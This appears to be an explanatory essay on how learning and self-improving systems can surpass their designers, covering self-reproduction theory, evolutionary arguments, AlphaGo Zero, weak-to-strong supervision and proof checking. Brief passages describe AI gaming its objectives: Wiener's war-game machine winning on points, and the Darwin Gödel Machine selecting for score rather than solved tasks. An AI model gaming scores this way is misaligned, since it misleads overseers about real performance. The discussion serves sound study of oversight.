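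He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of cooperating numbers appeared, and some of them repaired damage or lived as parasites on others. In 1959 and 1960 he had groups competing for a square play a simple board game for it, using part of each group's numbers as its strategy. In several runs, more of the groups came to play with at least some skill. Other runs did not show this, and in one a parasite stopped the improvement. So reproduction with inheritable mutations can improve game-playing, but whether it does depends on the rules of the world in which it happens.

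### A proposed threshold for language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that something like von Neumann's critical size applies to language models. They propose that the threshold is introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself. They conjecture that an AI system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it has this ability, and that without it, attempts at self-improvement will level off or go wrong.

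The mathematics starts from a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, who proved in 1938 that for any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. This lets a programmer write a program that works with its own complete source code. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source. It works much like u₀ + d(u₀), with one part holding a description and another both using and copying it.

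Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates what happened, and outputs a modified version of itself. Such programs provably exist, but they may not be good at improving themselves, since that depends on how they evaluate and modify their code.

They also state a result they call completeness, that a program of this form can reach every possible program through a series of self-modifications. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that the design puts no program out of reach if someone is free to choose the rule for self-modification. In their definitions, each program has one fixed rule, so a program whose rule is to leave its code alone will never change. The proof substitutes a rule that runs through the possibilities one by one and then outputs the desired program, and its evaluator accepts everything.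 It doesn't show that a given program will reach a better one.

Their other main theorem is that, conversely, if a system can work out and carry out any change to any part of itself, and nobody supplies its code from outside, then it must contain a description of itself and something to interpret it. This is basically because a finite text can't contain a complete literal copy of itself as one of its parts, so the self-description must be something the system expands, like von Neumann's tape.

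These conditions are demanding. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that can read its own code from a disk, because the code comes from outside the program. It also doesn't apply to a system that can change most but not all of itself, or to one that builds a separate successor. Although human engineers have no blueprint of their own brains, they have built chess programs that beat them.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the step from these theorems to language models is an analogy. They point out that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are far too numerous to fit into the text it can process at once. They also know of no evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights. Based on this and mixed experimental results, they judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection". That judgment is about today's designs and does not follow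 from Kleene's theorem.

The analogy also goes wrong on an important point, the role of blind mutation. Zhang and colleagues put blind mutation below the threshold, with the processes that degenerate, because a system that mutates at random has not computed the change itself. But in von Neumann's account, a machine above the critical size can survive random changes to its tape and pass them on. Blind mutation, together with selection, has also produced every complex organism. So even if there is an introspection threshold, it could only be a condition for one route to greater intelligence.

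### Evolution as an existence proof

Von Neumann's machines show that complexity can grow. For intelligence, there is a real example, since natural selection produced human minds without having a mind itself. Chalmers turned this into an argument for AI, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, report as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
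2. If evolution can do this, then we can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air could fly before people built machines that did. The argument is still common, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a version in which purposeful engineering should produce intelligence more efficiently than evolution did.

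Chalmers's first premise alone undermines the usual reason for the designer-limit claim, which is that intelligence has to come from something at least as intelligent. The words "without miracles" matter because someone who believes that God guided evolution can say that human intelligence did come from a greater one.

Evolution is not a designer, so it is not literally a counterexample to a claim about designers. But a designer can start an evolutionary process and leave it to run, as Barricelli did. Evolution can produce human-level intelligence without anyone setting it up, and it is hard to see why having a designer start the process would prevent that. Given enough time and the right conditions, a designer much less intelligent than we are could in principle produce minds like ours this way.

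Chalmers's second premise depends on how much time would be needed and how special the conditions would have to be, which are separate questions. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of supporting the premise. One is that evolution's success shows that the problem can't be extremely difficult, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method. The other is that we could imitate evolution itself on fast enough computers. Both assume that it was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce human intelligence.

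### Only the winners are around to ask

That assumption is less secure than it looks. If human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, we would expect to find that it evolved on ours. But if it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, whoever lives on that planet will also find that it evolved there. Every civilization that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve comes from a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Because of this observation selection effect, we may learn very little from our own existence about how hard it was.

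The effect casts doubt on the inference that the problem is easy enough for us to solve, but not on the existence proof. If evolution succeeded once, success is possible, even if it took 10¹⁰⁰⁰ failures.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people but haven't seen your room number. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist, and so think heads and tails equally likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses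 on which more people exist, so you should start out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads. After finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms, you should think the two equally likely.

If we accept the self-indication assumption, the objection to the evolutionary argument mostly disappears. There would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily, so we should be almost certain that its evolution isn't extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made the hypothesis that it is extremely hard a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who reasons this way should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false. They recognize that many people will see this as a reason to doubt the assumption. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like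 us, we should be certain that it does.

With the self-sampling assumption alone, we have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. Every step in our own ancestry had to happen for us to be here, but similar steps didn't have to happen in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately from us. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

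This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal does not take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the step from there to human intelligence, since no other living species has reached that level. Octopus intelligence may also work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can't easily be turned into a scientist. And all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons themselves may have been a very lucky accident.

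The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence did not require many very unlikely steps. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied a model in which intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and we appeared with 1.1 billion left, we appeared four fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, intelligence would appear that early on only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where it evolves. With 20 steps the figure would be about 1%, and with 100 steps about two in ten billion.

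A single step could still have been almost impossibly hard. Hanson compares this with burglars who have one hour to pick five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years to pick, the successful burglars will have picked it in about a quarter of an hour. We can't infer from the model how hard the hardest step was, but it does imply that in successful cases the steps are spread over the whole period. Any given earlier step therefore had only about a one in 700 chance of falling within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

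This matters for AI because engineers don't have to repeat every step that led to intelligence. If the lucky accident was the origin of life or of complex cells, it doesn't hinder someone who already has computers. Extreme luck in the evolution of brains would count against AI, and the evidence from octopuses and crows is most useful on that question. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on the self-sampling assumption, the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. That seems fair, but it falls well short of showing that engineers will find AI easy to build.

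### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Evolution also had many attempts. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If producing a human mind takes that many trials, knowing it is possible may not help us much.

To estimate the computing power needed, they start with the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects and give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second in a very simple model. A highly detailed model could take around 10¹⁰, while a model that simulates neurons in groups might need only one to ten operations per second for each neuron. The simulation also has to run a billion times faster than life to fit a billion years of nervous system evolution into one year.

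Shulman and Bostrom put the result at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though multiplying their inputs gives a lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶. They assumed that computers improve by a factor of ten every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take about 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and almost 190 to reach 10⁴⁴.

An engineer could avoid much of this computation. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into things like the arms race between immune systems and parasites. It also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and got stuck with designs that a person would have seen how to improve. Nobody knows how much computation an engineer would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 25 would reduce the estimate of 10³⁴ operations per second to a billion,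 which an ordinary laptop can do, but saving five would reduce the estimate of 10⁴⁴ only to 10³⁹.

However, the calculation leaves out the computing needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to simulate. It also assumes that simulating one planet would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone copying evolution step by step would have to simulate an infeasible number of planets.

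These figures are for one method, and engineers can use others. People built aircraft without breeding birds, and built AlphaGo Zero without simulating a billion years of animal life. But if engineers don't copy evolution, its success is weaker evidence about their own chances. We then need an independent reason to think they are good at this kind of problem. Shulman and Bostrom add that if we were confident enough in the engineers, we wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

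Even a successful repetition of evolution would get us only to the human level, since that is as far as evolution has gone. But smarter designs may be possible, because evolution can stop improving intelligence when the drawbacks for the animal outweigh the benefits. A more capable brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from better learning. A machine with a power supply and no predators would not face the same trade-offs.

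The brains of slow and brilliant people are very alike, but this does not mean that little work remains in designing a better one. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares the situation to owning a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one takes an afternoon because someone has already designed a fast car, whereas designing the first rocket car might take two centuries. If people differ in intelligence largely because some carry more harmful mutations than others, then a genius is a less damaged copy of the design we all share, and we can learn little from the gap between a genius and a slow person about how hard it would be to design a better mind.

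## How learning systems come to outperform their programmers and teachers

Since the 1950s, engineers have written programs that learn from experience rather than by imitating evolution. The programmer supplies a procedure for adjusting the program, and the program's experience determines the adjustments. Such a program can learn from the results of its actions, combine the work of many people who make different mistakes, and learn from a weak teacher how to use abilities it already has.

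### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built something close to Ashby's proposed chess machine, but for checkers, which has simpler rules. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 to 10 hours of playing time.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position. To compute the score, it measured features of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move, multiplied each measurement by a weight, and added the results. Samuel defined 38 features without knowing how much each one mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. The program used 16 at a time. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 features from 38, even before setting the weights, so Samuel could never have compared them all himself.

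To find good weights, the program scored each position in two ways. It applied the formula directly, and it looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards, assuming each side would make its best move. The look-ahead score is usually more reliable because it includes the effects of captures that the formula alone misses. When the two scores differed, the program changed the weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score.

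Samuel also had two versions of the program play each other. Alpha changed its formula during the game, while Beta kept the same one. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. After Alpha lost about three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to force a change in its play.

In a test series of 28 games, the program played extremely badly for the first seven. By the end it was roughly a better-than-average player, although it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. The program became better than Samuel, its programmer, but even the much stronger version described some years later in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* could not outplay the masters.

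Samuel had to tell the program that having more pieces than its opponent was good. If he had reversed the sign of that term in its scoring formula, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away. He couldn't leave the term out, either. A formula that counted the squares on the board would always give the same score before and after looking ahead, and it would be useless for playing checkers. Comparing its own scores could make the program consistent, but it needed an outside standard to become good at the game.

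### The dispute with Wiener

In May 1960, Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited Samuel's program as evidence. Wiener thought that a program that could beat its programmer was no longer under the programmer's fully effective control, and that it showed originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted its strategy.

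Wiener also thought this was dangerous, because a machine can act faster than its makers can work out what it is doing. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

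Samuel was mostly talking about goals, and he had a point there, since his program tried to win only because he had told it what counted as doing well. As a claim about skill, the slogan has the same flaw as Lovelace's. Samuel put in a way of finding good weights, not the weights themselves, and the program played better than he did. Even on goals, his reply doesn't remove Wiener's worry, because an aim can follow from a programmer's instructions and still be one the programmer would have forbidden.

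Neither Samuel nor Wiener changed his position. Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) was still arguing against him in draft comments, where he called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

### Learning Go without human games

Samuel had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own terms, so a critic could say that all its ideas about checkers were really his. That objection does not work against AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built at the AI company DeepMind. It had no human games to learn from and no list of features to look for, only the rules and the positions of the stones. At its centre was a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable weights. The weights started out random,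 and training then repeated four steps:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
2. A search tries out ways the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have led to good positions so far. After 1,600 such trials, it produces improved move probabilities, *π*, based on how often it chose each move.
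3. The program uses *π* to pick a move, and carries on in this way for both sides until the game ends. The rules of Go then determine the result, *z*, which is 1 or −1.
4. The program adjusts the weights to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*, and uses the new weights in the next games.

In mathematical terms, step 4 reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

plus a small penalty for large weights. If the network's forecast was 0.2, for instance, the first part is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. The second part is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search.

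Suppose the network gives a high probability to a capture that usually works but in this position loses a group of stones three moves later. The search finds the loss and tries the capture less often. The network is then trained to give such captures a lower probability, so the next search starts from better guesses and can find subtler mistakes. Samuel's program also used look-ahead to correct its initial evaluations. AlphaGo Zero had far more computing power for this, and training on the results of millions of finished games kept its forecasts of the winner accurate.

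AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which, unlike AlphaGo Zero, used human data and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

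Computation during play also mattered a great deal. The larger version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the better player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and eventually favored previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders" late in training, although human beginners learn this kind of capture early.

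The designers' skill still made a difference, but it was skill in designing learning systems rather than in playing Go. Changing to a better type of network improved playing strength by about 600 Elo points, and combining two networks into one added about as much again. Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* extended the method to other games. Starting from random moves and the rules, the program again reached superhuman play within 24 hours.

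A computer can check a formal proof or test a piece of code, so proving theorems and writing code give quick, clear results, as games do. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, learning from results that a computer can check has become a standard part of training language models.

### Beating the players it imitates

A program that only imitates people seems much more likely to get stuck at their level. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written game records from the website Lichess, and never gave the models the rules or showed them a board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

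The models that had learned from players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model uses its probabilities to choose a move. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split among six bad moves, 10% each. A model that imitates the players faithfully finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most popular move finds it every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that in their idealized setting a faithful imitator can't do better than its best source, because its results are an average of everyone's. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the more popular moves, which in effect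 has the players vote on each move.

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose that three judges answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven judges this rises to about 92%, and with enough judges it gets as close to 100% as you like.

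Independence is essential to this. Suppose instead that on a fifth of the questions every judge has the same misconception, while on the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, independently. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority can now never do better than 80%:

| Number of judges | Independent mistakes | Shared misconception on a fifth of questions | All mistakes shared |
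|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 70% |

If the judges are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. When eleven independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 25% of the time.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, possibly because those players tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is something like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player is not a 2,000 player who makes random errors. They support this with their finding that players in the stronger group varied less in the moves they chose. However, all three models ended up near 1,500, which may have been the limit for such a small model playing without seeing the board.

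Most of the gain came from a limited number of positions where the vote avoided a blunder. The researchers caution that their result concerns removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. A model that follows the vote can play a better game than any of the players it learned from, though each of its moves is one that many of those players would have chosen.

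In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer could be the most common one without a majority, because the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives.

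Models could also succeed when non-experts shared misconceptions, as long as people wrote mainly about what they knew. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates what people usually write about law mostly imitates lawyers. In these experiments, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and with enough experts the models were nearly always right.

The most interesting test used questions that none of the experts could answer. If one expert knows where someone was born and another knows who governs that town, a model could put the two facts together. Models did so correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60% when they wrote out the intermediate step. This goes beyond voting, because no expert had supplied the answer. But combining two known facts is a small step, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't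 cover the discovery of new skills.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied whether a student can surpass a single weak teacher without a crowd to correct the teacher's mistakes. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, and used a small AI model to stand in for the people.

The experiment has three parts. A small model learns a task from correct answers and becomes the teacher. A large model, the student, then learns the task from the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. Finally, another copy of the large model learns from correct answers, to show how well the student could have done. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of success:

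performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that reproduced its teacher's answers exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a model about as capable as 2019's GPT-2 to teach GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. When they changed the training to make GPT-4 more confident in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap and came close to the level of GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 was right even on hard problems where the weaker model had failed.

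It did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and no method worked well on every kind of task. The best method for chess puzzles was a series of models of increasing size, each teaching the next. Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

The student can surpass its teacher because it already knows a great deal. A fluent French speaker who sees a beginner's clumsy translations can work out that the task is to translate into French, and then do it better. GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw any of the weak teacher's answers, which mainly showed it which of its abilities to use. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly proposes complementary knowledge as an explanation. If the student and teacher know different things, a student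 with 60% accuracy might, for example, reach 75% after lessons from a teacher with 70%.

The students in these experiments had already been trained before the weak teacher taught them, so the experiments do not show a weak teacher creating a strong mind. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on this earlier learning, called pre-training. They took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another at different stages of pre-training, and had a smaller model teach each snapshot to judge whether answers were helpful or harmless. Later snapshots surpassed the teacher but the earliest did not, and the improvement levelled off with further pre-training. The teaching changed only a simple final layer of the network, so almost everything the student knew must have come from pre-training.

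Yao and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which learning a task means finding the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. A random starting direction is almost unrelated to the right one, and on hard tasks a student that starts there learns almost nothing, even from correct answers. Pre-training can bring the student close enough to the right direction for the teacher's answers to guide it. They proved that the student's error then falls towards a limit, and that part of their bound on this limit is proportional to the square of the teacher's bias.

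Bias here means error in a consistent direction, and it does the same harm as a misconception that all the judges share. A student can average out a teacher's random errors, but it may learn a consistent error as if it were part of the task. In simulations, students trained for too long fell back towards the teacher's level because they had learned to copy its errors.

The biggest recent success came from training students only on the teacher's answers that seemed trustworthy. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that these students often did as well as students trained on correct answers, or better. The extra gain presumably came from the selection of examples, since no answer can be more accurate than a correct one. In strategy games, the gains also built up when each student taught a larger one. The final model, with 14 billion weights, did better than one trained on the same amount of correct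 data.

The filter mattered much more than the chain. Without the filter, the final model scored 38.1 when it learned directly from the weakest teacher, a model with 0.6 billion weights, and only 39.1 when it learned through a chain of teachers. At every step of the chain, people brought in a larger model that they had already pre-trained, and the previous model only taught it a task, so no model in the chain built a smarter one.

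### What the designers did not supply

All these systems surpassed a programmer, a teacher or the people they imitated by using information or computation that their designers did not personally supply. Samuel never worked through the look-ahead calculations that set his program's weights, and nobody at DeepMind told AlphaGo Zero which corner sequences were best. The chess models drew on the judgment of a great many players, and GPT-4 on text by far more people than any teacher could consult. (Whether the trained weights contain more information than the people who started the process put in depends partly on how one measures information.)

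Some of these sources of skill limit a learner more than others. A model that votes among human answers can do well only if people gave good ones. The rules of Go don't impose this limit, because they determine the winner of a game between two superhuman players as easily as between two beginners.

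## How a weaker judge can tell that a successor is better

A beginner can tell who won a Go game between two superhuman programs by counting the territory at the end, without understanding the moves. Every step in a series of improvements needs an evaluator to make this kind of judgment, because most changes to a working system make it worse.

Suppose that 10% of the changes a process tries improve the system by one unit, and the other 90% make it one unit worse. If the process keeps them all, ten changes leave the system eight units worse on average. If an evaluator recognizes the improvements and keeps only those, the system gets one unit better for about every ten changes tried. The evaluator can make surprisingly few mistakes before the system gets worse instead. If it accepts 80% of the improvements and 5% of the harmful changes, 64% of the changes it accepts are improvements, and the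 system gets better. If it accepts 20% of the harmful changes, that share falls to 31% and the system gets worse, even though the evaluator judges 80% of all changes correctly.

The evaluator has to be accurate, but it doesn't have to be as capable as the systems it compares, because telling which of two systems does better can be much easier than doing as well as either.

### Counting wins

The Elo scale shows how far a very simple judge can get. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

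*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For *D* = 200 this is about 0.76. To test whether a new program is 200 points stronger than the old one, a judge can have them play 100 games and count the wins. If the new program wins 76, luck is a very poor explanation, since a player would do that well against an equal opponent less than once in a million such matches (ignoring draws). The judge accepts the new program and waits for the next candidate.

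Ten such steps take 1,000 games and add up to 2,000 points, roughly the difference between a beginner rated 850 and a world champion. The last program would lose to the first about once in 100,000 games, according to the formula. The judge never has to evaluate a position, and the tenth match is no harder to judge than the first. However, somebody or something else has to come up with the ten better programs.

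Even this judge can go wrong in two ways. Elo ratings place all programs on a single scale of strength, but programs can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a series in which each program beats the one before might make no overall progress. A judge can guard against this by also playing each candidate against several older programs. A program can also win a short match by luck. If 15 wins out of 20 are enough to pass, a program no better than the old one will pass about 2% of the time, so a judge who tries fifty such programs will probably accept at least one, though a rematch usually exposes the mistake.

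### Checking proofs and programs

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference can be far greater for larger numbers.

Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find. Every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a program such as Lean can check each line, and doing so requires no understanding of why the proof works. If there are ten plausible ways to continue at each of 50 steps, someone looking for the proof faces 10⁵⁰ possible routes, while the checker examines only 50 steps.

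The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, says roughly that if a certain determinant calculated from a polynomial map is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map must reverse the first. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that in 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a three-dimensional map that breaks this rule. No mathematician had found such a map in 87 years, but many students could check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

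The invariant subspace problem needed more checking. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense, maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it.

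On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper proving that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal Claude model found the proof on November 14. After reading a construction that OpenAI had used for a weaker result, the model built a counterexample as the limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians had failed to settle the problem for decades, but Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof in less than three weeks.

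The model also wrote the proof in Lean, and two outside checkers accepted it. People then only have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the question. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) did this by expanding every definition in the statement. The audit confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert space and not the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. It also ran three checkers, and tested whether one of them would reject a proof by forbidding an axiom that the proof needs, which that checker correctly did.

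The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems, also came with a Lean version.

In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and it shows how weak the human judge can be. Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, which would take someone 17 years to read at 40 pages a day. But Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code with it, so a computer can check the proof, and people only need to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

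Computer programs are harder to judge than proofs. A judge can easily time a program, or check that a list of a million names is in order by comparing each name with the next. But tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so it can pass a thousand tests and still be wrong on most of the others.

### When a model judges its own work

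Many questions have no proof checker or final score. If checking an answer is easier than finding one, a language model can sometimes improve by judging its own answers. Suppose a model that is right half the time writes two independent answers to each question and chooses the one it thinks is better. Half the time, one answer will be right and the other wrong. If the model picks the right one in 80% of these cases, its accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. If it can only guess, its accuracy stays at 50%. Researchers call a model's advantage at judging over producing answers the generation-verification gap, and its size limits how much this method can improve accuracy.

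Revising an answer is riskier. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model criticizes its own answer, rewrites it and repeats the process. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement levels off after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues. Without outside information about which answers were right, the models in that study could not reliably correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it.

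A model can lower its score by revising its answers, even if it is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Suppose it gets 80% of its answers right, then fixes 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 8, so it ends up at 78%. It has four right answers for every wrong one, so to improve, it must be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The required ratio rises with accuracy, and for a model that starts at 95% it is more than 19.

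A model's mistakes in judging are also probably related to its mistakes in answering, because a misconception that leads it to a wrong answer will often lead it to approve that answer. Majority voting has a similar problem, since it can't correct a misconception that every voter shares. Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 work in which models' mistaken beliefs grew stronger when the models reflected on them.

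A model can also be too critical of a result if it relies on general impressions instead of checking the proof. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Claude was sceptical of its own finding at first and reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are.

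Sometimes an evaluator correctly identifies problems, but the model fails to fix them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote research papers and got AI reviews of their drafts. Across dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research. An evaluator can detect that an attempt has failed, but something else has to generate a better one.

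### Better scores without better systems

Most self-improving systems rely on an outside test, which avoids having a model approve its own mistakes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, is a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps new versions according to their scores on two sets of programming tasks. But this selects for whatever raises the score, which may include ways of getting points without solving the tasks.

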